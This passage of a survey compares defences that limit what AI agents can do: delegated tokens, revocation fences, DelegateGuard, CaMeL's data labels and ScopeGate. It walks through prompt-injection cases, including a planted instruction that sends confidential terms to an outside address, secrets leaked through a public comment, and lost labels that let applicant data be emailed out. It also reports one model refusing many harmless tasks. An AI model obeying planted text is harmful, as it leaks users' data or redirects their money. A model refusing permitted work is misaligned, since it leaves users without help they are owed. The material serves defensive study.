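In scripted scenarios, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand a delegated permission or reuse it in an unrelated session. Checking a three-level delegation chain typically took 0.15 milliseconds, so the check adds little delay.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark of prompt injection attacks. The last column shows how many percentage points fewer legitimate tasks the agents completed with AgentCap when nobody was attacking them:

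| Benchmark and model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, AgentCap | Loss of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

These benchmarks test a single agent calling tools, so the results support AgentCap's checks on individual calls but don't show whether its delegation rules work. The evidence for those rules is the nine scripted attempts, all of which a correct program should reject.

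The researchers wrote the AgentDojo policies by hand from the descriptions of the benchmark's tools and tasks. They froze the policies before running the tests, but a developer who doesn't know the tasks in advance would probably write policies that fit less well. The comparison with Progent is also harder to interpret because the model wrote Progent's policies during the task. With GPT-4o and no attack, agents completed 78% of AgentDojo's tasks under AgentCap and 68% under Progent, whereas Progent's own developers had found almost no loss of completed tasks. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao attribute the loss in their test to generated policies that blocked legitimate argument values the model had not anticipated.

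Some attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o only needed the agent to write a misleading reply, which a check on tool calls can't stop. Others used arguments or data fields that the policy left unprotected.

### A broker between the agents

In AgentCap, the agent that delegates a permission signs the child token. In Dantuluri and Sundi's design, a broker issues every token instead. The broker is a trusted program between the agents and their tools, and like PORTICO, it treats the model as untrusted.

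The user's grant becomes the first token. When the assistant delegates the editing, it presents its token to the broker, which issues a new, short-lived token covering only that subtask. Unlike AgentCap's rule, this exchange can narrow the scope, for example from a folder to document 17. The broker also ties the new token to the editor's workload identity, a cryptographic identity that the infrastructure gives to one running program. A copied token is useless without this identity, just as a copied token in Cloudflare's design is useless without the secret key.

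The editor can't hand its token to the proofreader either, because the token wouldn't match the proofreader's identity, so the editor has to return to the broker for another exchange. Every tool call also goes through the broker, which checks the token and records the chain of delegations behind it. When the broker revokes a token, it also revokes every token derived from it. But agents can't delegate or call tools while the broker is unavailable.

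Dantuluri and Sundi tried 11 attacks on the broker, including widening a token during an exchange, delegating another agent's token and using the child of a revoked token, and all of them failed. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged or altered tokens, as any correct signature check should. In another test, it accepted a call with a stolen token when the attacker also presented the victim's workload identity. The design therefore depends on how well the infrastructure protects those identities.

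The researchers then measured how much a hijacked sub-agent could reach in 2,000 random scenarios, with 8,100 possible combinations of tool and resource. A sub-agent that received its parent's full credential could reach all 8,100, while one with a token from the broker could reach 1.5 on average. The size of this gap depends on the number of combinations and the size of the subtasks, both of which the researchers chose. The more useful result is that adding tools to the system doesn't increase what a sub-agent can reach through the broker.

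The tests used no live model, and the researchers haven't connected the broker to any of the frameworks they examined. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code for others to test.

### When stopping the parent is not enough

Both systems refuse a call made with a revoked token or one of its descendants, provided the call reaches the gateway or the broker. Work that a service has already accepted may never return there. Zhu and Wang construct a case in which everything the runtime can observe suggests that the work has stopped when it hasn't. In their case, an agent has made a reservation and put a message in a queue before the shutdown begins. If the reservation is for a meeting room, the sequence could look like this:

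```
 0 s    sub-agent reserves a room and queues a message to confirm it
20 s    user stops the task; booking service acknowledges the cancellation
21 s    issuer revokes the assistant's token
22 s    assistant's process ends
30 s    remote worker reads the message and confirms the room
```

The company has now booked a room that the user no longer wants, although every report the runtime received was true. The booking service had received the cancellation, the issuer had stopped accepting the token, and the process had ended. But the message was already in the queue, and the worker didn't need the assistant's token to confirm a reservation that the service had already authorized.

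Shutting down every sub-agent may not withdraw all access, because jobs already in the queue can still run. Permission can also outlive an agent in a scheduled job, a token derived from an earlier one, or a webhook (a request that one service sends another when an event occurs). A weekly job is particularly easy to miss because it may have nothing in the queue today but still create new work next Monday.

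### Cancellation in the agent protocols

The acknowledgement at 20 seconds follows the usual rules for cancelling long-running work. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension, a server can respond to a slow tool call with a task number and finish the work in the background. The client checks the task's status periodically and can ask the server to cancel it. The server must acknowledge the request but doesn't have to stop the work, so the status may remain "working" and the task may still finish normally. The client may delete its record of the task as soon as it has sent the request, in which case it may never receive the outcome.

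*Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) explains that the November 2025 version of the protocol returned a task's state when a client cancelled it, whereas the July 2026 version returns only an acknowledgement. The July version also removed the request that listed a client's tasks, because a protocol without sessions has no natural way to determine whose tasks to show. A runtime that loses its task numbers therefore has no standard way to ask the server what is still running. The extension recommends that clients save the numbers in durable storage, which makes sense for shutdowns as well as crashes.

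Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different developers work together, doesn't guarantee cancellation either. According to pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, the documentation for one A2A client library, cancellation may fail because the task has already finished or doesn't support it. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for cancelling A2A tasks on Google's service, tells clients to expect no more updates about the task if the agent supports cancellation. The task may still have effects after the updates stop, and the client may be unable to check, because A2A is meant for agents that don't reveal their internal state to one another.

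Requiring every server to stop on request would be unreasonable, since a server may already have sent an email or passed the work to another company. The runtime therefore shouldn't treat an acknowledgement of a stop request as proof that the work has stopped.

### Checking that a withdrawn grant has no effects left

Zhu and Wang propose a procedure for checking whether a withdrawn grant can still cause new effects. They call the original grant, from which all delegated work draws its permission, the root. Work under a root is quiescent once the root's old permission can no longer produce a new effect at any service the procedure covers.

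A central ledger first retires the root's current epoch, for example by moving the root from epoch 4 to epoch 5. After that, nothing can issue or extend a permission under epoch 4. In the same step, the ledger freezes the list of services, message channels and sinks that the old work could reach, along with the list of messages already sent under epoch 4.

Retiring the epoch doesn't stop the queued message, because the sub-agent sent it earlier. Each sink therefore installs a fence, which refuses any further effect that relies on epoch 4. Like the checks for withdrawn approvals, the fence applies at commit time. The sink processes effects and the fence in a single order, so every effect comes either before or after the fence, even if the ledger's and sink's clocks disagree.

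If the booking service installs its fence at 25 seconds, it refuses the confirmation at 30 seconds. If it installs the fence at 35 seconds, the room is already booked, and the service must provide a receipt for the booking it accepted before the fence. The work can still become quiescent, because quiescence concerns only new effects.

Messages between services need separate accounting. A message can be missed if the sending service reports an empty outbox just before sending it and the receiving service reports an empty inbox just before it arrives. Zhu and Wang give each message a unique number and require exactly one final outcome for it: a known service accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired under a deadline that a service enforces. Comparing totals isn't enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out. When a service accepts a message, the resulting job must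 also end or move to another valid grant.

A verifier then combines the evidence from all the services and reaches one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every sink has a fence, and every job and message under the old epoch is accounted for |
| Not quiescent | Something is still live, such as an open job or an unsettled message |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing or contradictory, and nothing is known to be live |

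If the booking service reports an open job and the mail service doesn't answer, the verdict is "not quiescent", because one live job rules out quiescence. If the booking service has finished and the mail service still doesn't answer, the verdict is "indeterminate". Neither verdict changes to "quiescent" without new evidence, however long the wait.

If a service can neither list its unfinished jobs nor install a fence, a verifier may be unable to tell reliably whether the service has no jobs left or has one that will run tomorrow. A server that offers only the Model Context Protocol's cancellation acknowledgement would therefore leave the verdict indeterminate.

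### Why deleting a shared worker can revoke too much

Workers often serve several people, so deleting every worker that received any permission from the root would be simpler but could stop work that is still authorized. Suppose Ana and Ben have each authorized the same sub-agent to translate document 17, and the sub-agent is using Ana's grant when she withdraws it. Deleting the sub-agent would also stop the translation for Ben, whose grant is still valid. Leaving the sub-agent alone would be wrong too, because the job would continue under Ana's withdrawn grant.

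Zhu and Wang solve this by moving the remaining work to Ben's grant in one step, which they call rebinding. The system first checks that Ben's grant is current and sufficient without Ana's. It then reauthorizes the same remaining work, with no wider effects than before, and issues a single-use receipt. Merely changing the name on the job from Ana to Ben could let work continue that Ben never had the authority to permit.

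To tell whether a job can continue after someone withdraws a grant, the system records each minimal set of grants that would be sufficient for the job, and which set the job is using. The translation has two such sets, one with only Ana's grant and one with only Ben's, so it can continue when Ana withdraws hers. A payment that needs approval from both Ana and Ben has a single set containing both grants, so it has to stop when Ana withdraws hers. As in ResidualAuth's cases, a list of current permissions alone wouldn't show this difference.

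### Tests without outside services

Zhu and Wang built a program that follows this procedure and ran it on 17 cases. In the main comparison, a separate worker process had already scheduled an effect before the shutdown began, and it tried to carry out the effect after acknowledging a cancellation:

| What happened besides the cancellation | The late effect |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Accepted in both cases |
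| The ledger retired the epoch | Accepted in the one case |
| The ledger retired the epoch and the sink installed a fence | Refused in both cases |

Because the three arrangements differ only in these steps, the comparison shows that the fence stops the late effect and that retiring the epoch alone does not. The fence also worked in one case where the program restarted and in one where a second process had loaded its data before the epoch changed.

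All 17 cases ended as the researchers had specified beforehand. The two cases with missing evidence stayed indeterminate, and the shared job moved correctly to the second root's current grant. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. The researchers then altered the recorded traces in 44 ways, such as moving a message's sending time to after the epoch had ended. They recomputed the digital fingerprints so that these would not reveal the changes, and the checker still rejected all 44.

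The tests involved no real providers. They wrote harmless entries to a local ledger and never contacted a remote service through the Model Context Protocol or A2A. The results show that the program follows its own rules in these cases, but not that a booking company or mail provider could or would install such a fence. Zhu and Wang also prove that the procedure never wrongly reports quiescence if the list of services is complete and every effect passes through a sink with a working fence, so the proof would not apply if a webhook had been forgotten.

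The procedure is guaranteed not to report "quiescent" falsely, but its result may stay indeterminate forever if a provider goes offline permanently. The operator then has to decide how to contain whatever might remain. A deadline on the message can help, as long as a service that handles the message enforces it. If the queue had discarded the booking message after 25 seconds, the worker would have found nothing to confirm at 30 seconds. A developer who puts an expiry time on the assistant's token should therefore also put one on the messages and reservations the assistant leaves behind.

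## What harm remains when every tool is narrow?

Suppose every safeguard described so far works. The office assistant can read and write document 17, a contract, and share it once with the client, and the runtime revokes each right on time. The assistant can still change a delivery date to a wrong one, because its job is to edit the contract. It can also write the lowest price the company would accept, which the user mentioned in the conversation, into the opening paragraph. When the assistant uses its permission to share the document, the client receives both the wrong date and the confidential price.

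Both mistakes can happen without an attacker, though planted text can also cause them. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes how researchers used text in a PDF to make an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. The agent needed only permission to answer. A permission specifies an object and an operation, not whether the agent's statements must be true.

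Secrets are a little easier to protect, because an agent can't disclose what it has never read. But some tasks require the agent to know a secret. An assistant that negotiates a sale, for example, has to know the lowest price it may accept.

### What DelegateGuard stops

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo et al., 2026) examines which leaks a capability system can prevent when agents delegate work. DelegateGuard is a monitor outside the model that checks every tool call, message, memory write and delegation. As in AgentCap, agents can narrow a permission when they pass it on, but not widen it. Each grant specifies its holder, a purpose, the operations and destinations it allows, and the kinds of data it covers, which are marked by labels such as "confidential contract".

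In the paper's main example, an agent summarizes a confidential contract and asks a worker to format the summary. The worker may transform the text and send it to the user. A planted clause tells the worker to send the contract's restrictive terms to an outside web address first. The monitor blocks this because the address is not one of the worker's permitted destinations. The worker also can't create a helper with wider access than its own. If the user cancels the task, every permission derived from it stops working.

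Any correct monitor would refuse a destination that the grant doesn't include, so the researchers also built an adversary that tries to stay within its permissions. It made 26 attacks of six kinds. Two kinds were controls that requested access outside the grant. The other four were disguising the purpose of a call, declaring that secret data had no label, passing a secret to another agent through shared memory, and putting the secret in a message to a permitted public destination.

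DelegateGuard let three of the 26 attacks leak data. All three came from a code-review workflow, where the agent's legitimate job is to post a comment that outsiders can read.

The researchers then ran five complete workflows under attack and without one, comparing DelegateGuard with four baselines:

| Defence | Attacked runs that leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
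| List of allowed destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Check of labels against destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Output monitor that blocks any message containing the secret | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

The 20% reflects the choice of workflows. One of the five ends in a public comment, and all of DelegateGuard's leaks came from that one. A company should expect fewer such leaks if its agents write only to internal systems, and more if they mostly post in public.

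In this table, DelegateGuard looks no better than a simple list. It did better in ten further cases, blocking all of them while the list blocked none. In five, a worker tried to send data after the user had cancelled the task. In the other five, it tried to send the wrong kind of data to an allowed destination.

DelegateGuard also depends on the trusted software that turns the user's task into the first grant. Adding one outside web address to that grant for convenience let 30 of 45 attacks succeed, although the monitor worked as before.

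### Why a monitor that ignores content can't stop the leak

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that the code-review leak is not a bug in their program. Their Proposition 1 concerns any monitor that decides from the holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of delegation, and ignores what the message contains and how long it is. If such a monitor permits a destination that outsiders can observe, an agent can send a secret there. The argument goes as follows:

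1. The task requires at least one harmless message to the public destination, so the monitor must allow some combination of holder, purpose, labels, operation and destination.
2. The agent prepares a second message with the same combination but puts the secret in the text.
3. The monitor doesn't look at the text or its length, so the two messages are identical to it.
4. It allowed the harmless message, so it allows the one with the secret.
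5. Anyone who can see the destination reads the secret.

The proof is short because its conclusion nearly follows from the definition of the monitor. It is useful because it shows that further narrowing of the same kind won't help. Its weakest step is the assumption that both messages have the same labels. In the adversary tests, the agent declared the labels itself and could leave one out. If trusted software attached the labels instead, and the secret had a label the destination didn't accept, the monitor would refuse the message.

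Accurate labels would not have protected the code-review workflow, however. Its task was to comment on a vulnerability still under embargo, so the grant already allowed data labeled as embargoed in the comment. A useful remark and a full description of the flaw would have had the same label.

Tran-Truong and colleagues conclude that public destinations need a second check that examines the content, along with explicit rules for releasing confidential data. A developer can also restrict the form of the message. If the agent can only choose between "approve" and "request changes", each comment can disclose at most one yes-or-no fact.

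### One tool reads and another publishes

Tools that would each be safe alone can also cause harm in combination. Suppose the client already has the link to the contract, document 17, and the user asks the assistant to update the contract's staffing cost from the payroll in document 212. The task needs one tool that reads document 212 and another that writes to document 17. With both tools, the assistant could copy payroll data into the contract, where the client could read it.

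Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A runtime can forbid such combinations, as elastic least privilege does, but a rule against reading the payroll and then writing to a shared document would also block the staffing update the user wants. The runtime could instead allow both tools and track the data that passes between them.

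### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known system that does this. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it builds on his own earlier proposal to use two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python, without ever seeing the documents. A quarantined model reads the documents but can't call tools. For the staffing update, the program might be:

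```
payroll = read("212")
total   = quarantined_model("Find the total staffing cost", payroll)
write("17", total)
```

An instruction hidden in the payroll can change the result of the second line. The quarantined model might return the chief executive's salary instead of the total, and the third line would then publish it. The instruction can't add a fourth line, because the privileged model wrote the program before anything opened the payroll.

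CaMeL's second protection deals with this. The interpreter that runs the program labels each value with its source and who may read it. Values computed from other values inherit their labels, so `total` has the payroll's label. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If the policy for `write` requires that everyone who can open document 17 may also read the new text, the interpreter stops the call, because the client can open the document but may not read the payroll.

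These labels, which CaMeL calls "capabilities," are tags on pieces of data, and they have an effect only when a policy checks them. They are not capabilities in Hardy's sense, which name an object and let the holder use it.

The interpreter would block the correct total as well as the salary, since both come from the payroll. It can then ask the user, but the user has to notice which number is about to be sent and may, as Willison warns, be tired of such questions. The policies also apply to only one call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that they can't naturally express a requirement on the whole run, such as requiring the agent to eventually disable a link it has shared.

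### What the labels cost

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, with its policies switched off and then on. With the policies off, only the separation of the two models protects the agent. Some attack runs did not finish, so the last column counts completed runs:

| Model and setting | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
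|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, policies off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The policies stopped the last few attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. AgentDojo is a weak test of whether that tradeoff is worthwhile. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attacker needs a step that the program for the user's task would never include, so separating the models is normally enough to stop the attack. A benchmark with more attacks on the data itself would be a better test of the labels.

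*SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. Progent and SecureClaw's own system each completed 59. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with "comparable task performance", which is hard to reconcile with these results. *Indirect Prompt Injections* found bugs in AgentDojo and similar tests that keep agents from completing every task, which may account for some of the failures. But those bugs would affect the other systems too, so they don't explain why CaMeL completed about half as many tasks.

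Better design may reduce this drawback. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, that also labels its data, but its program can mark a particular source as trusted in advance. Using GPT-5.2 with its checks on, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking tasks. Across three models, the attacker succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment.

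Labels can't stop that attack without also blocking the task, because the user told the agent to trust the file, and the harmful payment used the one tool and source that the task required. Garby and colleagues note that the same attack came up in CaMeL's evaluation, where it was classed as outside the threats CaMeL is meant to stop.

### Where the labels get lost

Tracking protects data only as far as the labels reach. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL sometimes treated untrusted text as trusted after the program inserted it into a longer string. They also describe a subtler leak, which in simplified form looks like this:

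```
poor = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold:  poor = False
if poor:                 rich = False
if rich:                 send an email
```

If the balance is high, the third line sets `poor` to False and labels it secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so the interpreter never labels `rich`, which still looks public. The policy allows the email, and its arrival reveals that the balance is high. An attacker can't normally write CaMeL's program, so this is more a gap in the guarantee than a practical attack.

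Data can also lose its label when one agent passes it to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave three cooperating agents their own copies of CaMeL and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The user asked for a summary on Slack. The coordinating agent received the database text as untrusted data, then put it into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

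Their remedy splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of data values that the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. The interpreter refuses any instruction that contains text from a tool. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own, and zero with the two-part messages. The researchers used no data policies in these tests. Even so, on a separate benchmark of professional tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The two-part messages lowered it by another 3.2 points on average.

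Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with branches for whatever the screen might show. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker can't add a step to the plan but can influence which of its steps the agent takes, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice that the plan says to click. A policy on labels helps little because "click at this position" has no fixed meaning.

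### Frameworks that check only the tool

Narrow arguments and data labels both require a check on the values in each call. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of some popular frameworks: LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent sees, but none checks by default whether that agent may use the particular values in a call. If a business gives its agent a tool for changing the account that receives its money, the framework accepts any well-formed account number the model supplies.

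This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. The business gave the framework its authority over payments, and the attacker's text supplies the name. Developers can add the missing check themselves. Mellafe Zuvic attacked no live service and doesn't present the defaults as vulnerabilities in the formal sense.

The paper's own check, ScopeGate, compares each value with a list that the operator writes and the model can't change. It also caps payments and blocks anything the policy doesn't cover. In a test with simulated payments, LangChain's ordinary path changed the account to the attacker's, and ScopeGate blocked the identical call. ScopeGate also blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorized attempts by a model that read ScopeGate's refusals and tried again. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in a small control test.

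These checks have to be exact. An early version of ScopeGate refused any amount greater than the ceiling, but it accepted "not a number", a special value that programs can store and that is not greater than anything. ScopeGate now requires an actual number within the range. Even a correct check still allows harm within the tool's scope, such as a refund to an approved customer who isn't owed one.

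### Would a sandbox be enough?

A sandbox doesn't need a separate policy for each task, and it can stop serious accidents. If the PocketOS agent had run in a sandbox that hid the stray token or blocked Railway's address, it could not have deleted the database.

The office assistant has to reach the document store, though, and harmful and legitimate share requests both go to the store's address. Some other check has to determine whether the document should be shared with that recipient.

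Tran-Truong and colleagues acknowledge that capability checks need a sandbox to keep agents from opening network connections that bypass the monitor. The two limits block different routes an agent could take to cause harm, and the sandbox is usually easier to install first.

### Models that resist injection

Stronger models follow fewer planted instructions. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defence. Mellafe Zuvic reports that 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action in an average of 60% of attacks, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. If this continues, a developer might reasonably ask whether policies are still worth maintaining.

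But a fixed set of attacks is an easy test. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's score as general resistance, because large tests with adaptive attackers have broken every frontier model tested. Results also depend heavily on wording. When Mellafe Zuvic presented the harmful action as part of the user's task, the rate at which GLM-4.7 attempted it rose from 28% to 100%. Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, since an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

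Resisting prompt injection can also make a model less useful. The University of Illinois paper *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* reports that one defence reached 97% to 98% security, but its score for preserving the data fell to between 43% and 46%, mostly because the model ignored suspicious text instead of treating it as data. In the multi-agent tests, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

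Some errors don't come from injection. A model can't tell that somebody has withdrawn an approval if nothing in its context shows it, as the paired cases by Choi and colleagues demonstrated. Noyan points out in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it reasons. Better models are most valuable for harm that permissions can't prevent, such as the false date in document 17, where the only safeguard is the judgment of whoever writes the text.

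### Monitoring and rollback

The remaining alternative is to let the agent work freely, watch what it does and undo its mistakes, which is probably better for some work. If the store keeps every version of document 17, the user can reverse a bad edit to a private draft in seconds. PORTICO's strict grants, by comparison, prevent the agent from completing about one coding task in ten. Noyan's design also has a mode that only records requests that don't fit the task, so a developer can see what a policy would block before enforcing it.

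A rollback can't take back information a client has already read, and it can happen only after somebody notices the mistake. A deleted database is obvious within minutes, but a wrong delivery date may go unnoticed until the goods are late.

A monitor that acts before the message leaves would avoid the first problem, but it may also block legitimate work. In the DelegateGuard tests, the output monitor stopped every leak but also blocked 80% of the legitimate work, because it couldn't distinguish disclosures the user wanted from those the user didn't. The test was also unusually easy because the researchers had planted a known marker in each secret, while a real monitor would have to recognize secrets the agent had reworded. A monitor with rules about who may receive which data would block less, but somebody would have to write those rules, and monitoring was supposed to avoid that work.

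Until the office assistant shares the contract with the client, version history can repair almost anything the assistant does to the draft, so loose limits on editing add little risk. The runtime can reserve its strictest checks, and the user's attention, for the one call that sends the contract.
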